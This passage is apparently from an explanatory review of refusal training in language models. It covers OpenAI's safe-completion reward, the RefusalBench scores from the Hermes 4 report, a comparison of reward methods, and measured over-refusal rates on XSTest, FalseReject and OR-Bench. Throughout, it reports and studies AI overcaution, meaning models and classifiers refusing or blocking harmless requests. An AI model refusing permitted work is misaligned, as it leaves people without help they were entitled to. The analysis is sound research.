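The full answer would have a safety score of 1 and receive the maximum reward if the request were plainly harmless, but would receive no reward if it were plainly malicious. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should also refuse when a user states an intent to do harm, even if the information is general enough to be allowed otherwise. In that case, the refusal with reasons and alternatives should score highest.

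When the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, but a flat refusal can also score as low as a dangerous answer. If a model only ever gave those two responses to a malicious request, the reward would not train it to prefer the refusal. To avoid starting from that position, OpenAI first trains the model to imitate examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance within the safety policy's limits, and a polite refusal with a reason and alternatives.

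Under this formula, a model can also earn a higher expected reward by risking a safety score of 0. Suppose an answer with full details would be perfectly helpful, and the safety grader has a probability v of scoring it 0 and otherwise scores it 1. Its expected reward is 1 − v, which is higher than the 0.6 for general guidance whenever v is below 40%. Subtracting points for disallowed content, as OpenAI's earlier rule-based method does, can bring the expected reward for full details below that for general guidance.

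OpenAI changed its written policy as well. Under the old policy on wrongdoing, the model was supposed to refuse requests that sought advice on breaking the law or looked too much like they did. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier. A user can now get a broad overview of the methods car thieves use, but not detailed instructions.

OpenAI tested the approach on two pairs of models. It trained the first pair to differ only in their safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differ in many other ways. The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Each model responded to each prompt four times, and a reasoning model graded the responses.

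In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses to ambiguous prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and ambiguous prompts, and by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe responses was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on ambiguous prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

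The rise in helpfulness on malicious prompts probably reflects better refusals rather than more unsafe answers. The scale gives a flat refusal 1 point, safety education 2, and suitable concrete alternatives 3, so a model can gain two points while withholding everything the user asked for. The helpfulness averages also exclude every response the grader judged unsafe.

Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five people judged each pair of responses without seeing OpenAI's policy.

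| Comparison | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers also preferred safe-completion when OpenAI asked them to weigh helpfulness and safety together. This is better evidence than satisfaction ratings of partial compliance, because the reviewers had to consider harm as well.

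Unsafe responses were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

The evidence on over-refusal itself is weaker. The main comparisons measure how helpful models are on benign prompts instead of how often they refuse them. The controlled comparison found only a small gain, and it changed both the imitation examples and the reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula. The strongest result is that OpenAI replaced flat refusals of doubtful and malicious requests with more useful responses, without making the model less safe overall.

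Some researchers prefer to keep refusals and make them more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to add explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

### A benchmark that rewards answering

In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) go much further in treating refusal as a fault. They developed the open Hermes 4 models at Nous Research and tested them on RefusalBench, a set of 166 handwritten prompts covering 32 categories of requests that leading models typically refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether each response is a refusal. The model gets credit for not refusing in 29 categories and for refusing in the other three, which cover harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

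| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.8 |

If the prompts are spread evenly over the categories and each is worth one point, a model that refused everything would score about 9 out of 100. GPT-5 scores close to that, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, scores lower. This could happen if the small model responded to suicidal users with support that the judge didn't count as a refusal.

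A high score shows that a model is willing to answer, but not that it should have answered. Outside the three exceptions, a refusal gets no credit however dangerous the request is, and the judge doesn't check whether an answer does harm. A refusal with useful alternatives scores no higher than "I can't help with that", although safe-completion treats the two very differently.

Teknium and colleagues present RefusalBench as an evaluation and don't say that they trained on it. Hermes 4 learned by imitating about five million examples, and the developers selected some of these using roughly a thousand automatic checks. They describe five sets of these checks, which cover things such as output format and the use of software tools. None of the five scores refusals. But RefusalBench runs on the same software as the checks, and they call its scores rewards. They could easily have used it to select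 training examples, and the report doesn't rule this out.

### What a refusal is worth under each method

| Method | Harmless request | Ambiguous request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores from Wu and colleagues | Loses to an answer that seems about as harmless | Depends on how much harm the scorer sees in the answer | Usually beats a harmful answer |
| Balanced pairs | Loses to an answer | Left to extrapolation | Beats an unsafe answer |
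| SEAR | Loses reward for refusing | Depends on whether the prompt is in the harmful or harmless set | Nearly full reward for the answer, flat or explained |
| Safe-completion | Little reward | Less than useful, safe guidance | Most reward if it explains and offers alternatives, little if flat |
| RefusalBench | No credit, outside three categories | No credit, outside three categories | No credit, outside three categories |

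The methods differ most on ambiguous requests, such as the parent's request to read a daughter's messages. If SEAR's developers had labeled that prompt harmful, a flat refusal and advice about parental controls would both earn almost the full reward for the answer, because the moderation tool would probably find nothing wrong with either. If they had labeled it harmless, a refusal would lose reward and instructions for secret monitoring might score well. Llama 2's switch between two reward models has the same weakness.

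Safe-completion can rank all three responses without determining what kind of parent is asking. Advice about parental controls is both safe and useful, so it should score higher than the flat refusal, and also higher than the monitoring instructions if the safety grader rates them as a serious privacy violation. The difficulty is then in the grading, which requires estimating how much harm a given amount of detail could do.

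### Over-refusal in current models

Over-refusal has nearly disappeared on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the current models it tested refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts, counting only unanimous refusals written by the model itself. The range was 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. A developer who used only XSTest could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

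Some refusals come from separate classifiers that providers run alongside the model, which can stop a request before or during the response. On a difficult set of harmless prompts from OR-Bench, such a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal, and training the model with better preference data or a different reward would not prevent those blocks.

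Detecting refusals by their opening words has also become less reliable. Across all the prompts in the same study, phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while an AI judge put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, phrase matching found 7.0% and the judge 11.5%, because Opus tends to decline in a conversational way. A training penalty based on phrases would apply to some of GPT-5 mini's answers and miss many of Opus 5's refusals.
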